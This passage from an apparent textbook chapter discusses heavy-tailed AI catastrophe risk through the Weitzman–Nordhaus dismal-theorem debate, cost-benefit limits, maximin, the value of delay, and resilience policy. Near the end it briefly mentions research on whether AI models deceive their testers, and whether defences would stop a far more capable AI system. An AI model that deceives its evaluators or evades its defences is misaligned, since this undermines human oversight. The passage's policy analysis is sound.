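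Climate economists had a related argument about how to combine estimates. Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, treating them as rival models that might each be right. Nordhaus objected that studies based on different data should be combined as evidence about one quantity, which makes extreme values less likely. Forecasters of AI risk mostly share the same public evidence but interpret it differently, so Weitzman's approach is more appropriate for their estimates, provided that every forecaster deserves equal credence.

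Nordhaus (2009) concludes in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010) illustrates these conditions with a simpler model, in which the chance that a disaster leaves people with less than a fraction c of their normal consumption (everything they buy and use) falls like c^a as c gets smaller. Economists often assume that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, at a rate given by a number η. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

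When η is above 1, the loss of wellbeing near zero consumption grows like 1/c^(η−1), so the chance that this loss exceeds u is proportional to

u^(−a/(η−1)).

The tail exponent for wellbeing is therefore a/(η − 1), and the expected loss is infinite only when η is at least a + 1. Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower estimate, the expected loss is infinite only if η is at least 3.4, whereas Nordhaus's climate model uses 2.

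These data are reassuring about national wars and depressions, which countries survived, often with help from abroad. They are weak evidence about a disaster that affects every country at once, and no evidence about extinction. Nordhaus's criticism of the assumed value of wellbeing is stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^20, which nobody would accept.

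Weitzman agrees that society wouldn't pay an infinite amount. The infinity is a sign that the answer depends on extremes we know very little about. Limiting the loss makes the figure finite but still large, and it depends on where the limit is set and how the tail approaches it.

### Why a large expected loss doesn't settle what to do

The textbook uses a lottery to show how fragile cost-benefit calculations can be. Of every 1,000 players, 999 typically win $15 and one loses $10,000, so the chance of losing is 0.1% and the average gain is about $5. If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead, the player loses about $15 on average. The break-even point is at 0.15%, and few people could distinguish these probabilities for an event that has never happened. Hendrycks concludes that such calculations are unsuitable for black swans. But if nobody knows the probabilities well enough to tell whether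 a technology is worth the risk, it is also hard to tell how much prevention is worth.

Even a good estimate of the expected loss wouldn't determine policy, because a measure should be judged by how much it reduces that loss, compared with its cost. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroid impacts so large that no policy could prevent them. They might dominate the expected loss, but they are irrelevant to the choice of policy.

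Suppose catastrophes account for 10 units of expected loss a year and ordinary AI harms for 5. A safety budget could reduce expected loss from catastrophes by 5% or from ordinary harms by 20%. Spending it on ordinary harms prevents 1 unit of loss, twice as much as spending it on catastrophes, even though catastrophes make up two thirds of the total. Giving extra weight to catastrophes makes sense only if known measures would make them noticeably less likely or less severe.

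Nordhaus suggests a practical test of whether the tail matters to a decision. A planner deciding how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault can first consider events with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the tail matters little. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 without settling, the decision depends on the least likely events considered. An AI developer could do the same with a proposed safeguard by asking whether the choice would change as the scenarios became more extreme.

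Kolt considers the maximin principle for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, regulators choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it is usually a poor guide to public policy but valuable in some cases of this kind. With AI, however, the rule may not settle the choice. Unrestricted development could end in extinction, but so could a strict ban, if it left people without a tool they needed to stop a pandemic. The worst cases would then be equally bad, and regulators would have to go back to judging which is more likely.

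The benefits of AI may also be heavy-tailed. A single treatment discovered by AI could save more lives than thousands of ordinary improvements. If AI has not yet found such a treatment, estimates based on past outcomes will be too low for AI's expected benefits as well as its expected harms. The argument from heavy tails therefore supports caution only if there is also a reason to give losses more weight than gains.

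That reason could be permanence. People die while waiting for a delayed cure, but later generations still benefit from it, whereas extinction would end all benefits. Suppose caution delays AI's benefits by a year. If those benefits would otherwise continue at a steady rate for 1,000 years, and we count nothing else, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. If people value each year's benefits 3% less than the previous year's, the entire future is worth only about 33 years of benefits at the present rate, so the delay must lower the chance by about 3 points. Much of the disagreement over precaution is about how much to value the distant future and whether delay would make AI safer.

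Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it would. They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave more people dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all at once. In the 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they estimate that restrictions could gain only a few months, though defenders could use that time. As an example of the downside of caution, they note that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

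They prefer resilience, or preparing to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, looking for weaknesses in hospital and power grid systems, and building early-warning systems. These measures would help against many disasters that don't involve AI, so even people who reject the argument from heavy tails have reason to consider them. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project say that controls on AI are not enough unless the systems also have the right goals. The main question is whether defences that work against human attackers would also stop an AI system much more capable than the defenders.

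### Waiting, quiet years and wasted preparation

The textbook warns against three mistakes that are easy to make about rare disasters. One is the delay fallacy, which is putting off action until more information arrives. Waiting is usually reasonable when tails are thin, because each new observation improves the estimate and no single event can do enormous damage. When tails are heavy, most new observations are ordinary events that reveal little about extremes, and a disaster may happen before enough information arrives. For example, governments that ignored epidemiologists' advice to stockpile protective equipment had to compete for it when COVID-19 arrived.

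The case against waiting for evidence also depends on whether people can correct course later. Weitzman points out that about 35% of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere after 100 years, so nobody can quickly undo a bad outcome. A company can switch off an AI model on its own servers, but not the copies that people have downloaded. The case against waiting is therefore strongest for safeguards that have to be in place before an irreversible release.

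Researchers can also study how errors spread between agents, or whether models deceive the people who test them, without waiting for a catastrophe. The results may be more useful than many more years of ordinary incident reports.

Another mistake is to treat a lack of disasters as proof of safety. How much a quiet period should reassure us depends on how likely a disaster was to happen during it. Suppose we think the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After ten quiet years, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to 26%. If the choice is between 1% and 0.1%, the probability of the higher figure falls only to 48%. These calculations also assume that the risk stayed constant, but AI systems from ten years ago could not have caused most of the disasters that people now worry about. Human extinction also cannot appear in the record, because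 no one would survive to record it.

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention can look like wasted effort. If an epidemiologist predicts many deaths and people respond by washing their hands and avoiding crowds, fewer people die and the forecast looks wrong. But if no disaster was coming, none will follow a useless precaution either, so an organisation could defend any safety budget by pointing to disasters that didn't happen.

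Deliberate tests can help show whether a precaution works. Kolt describes a scheme that pays people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems, and suggests that policymakers check it by secretly planting some flaws. If participants found nine out of ten of the planted flaws, that would be evidence that the scheme works, even in a year without accidents.
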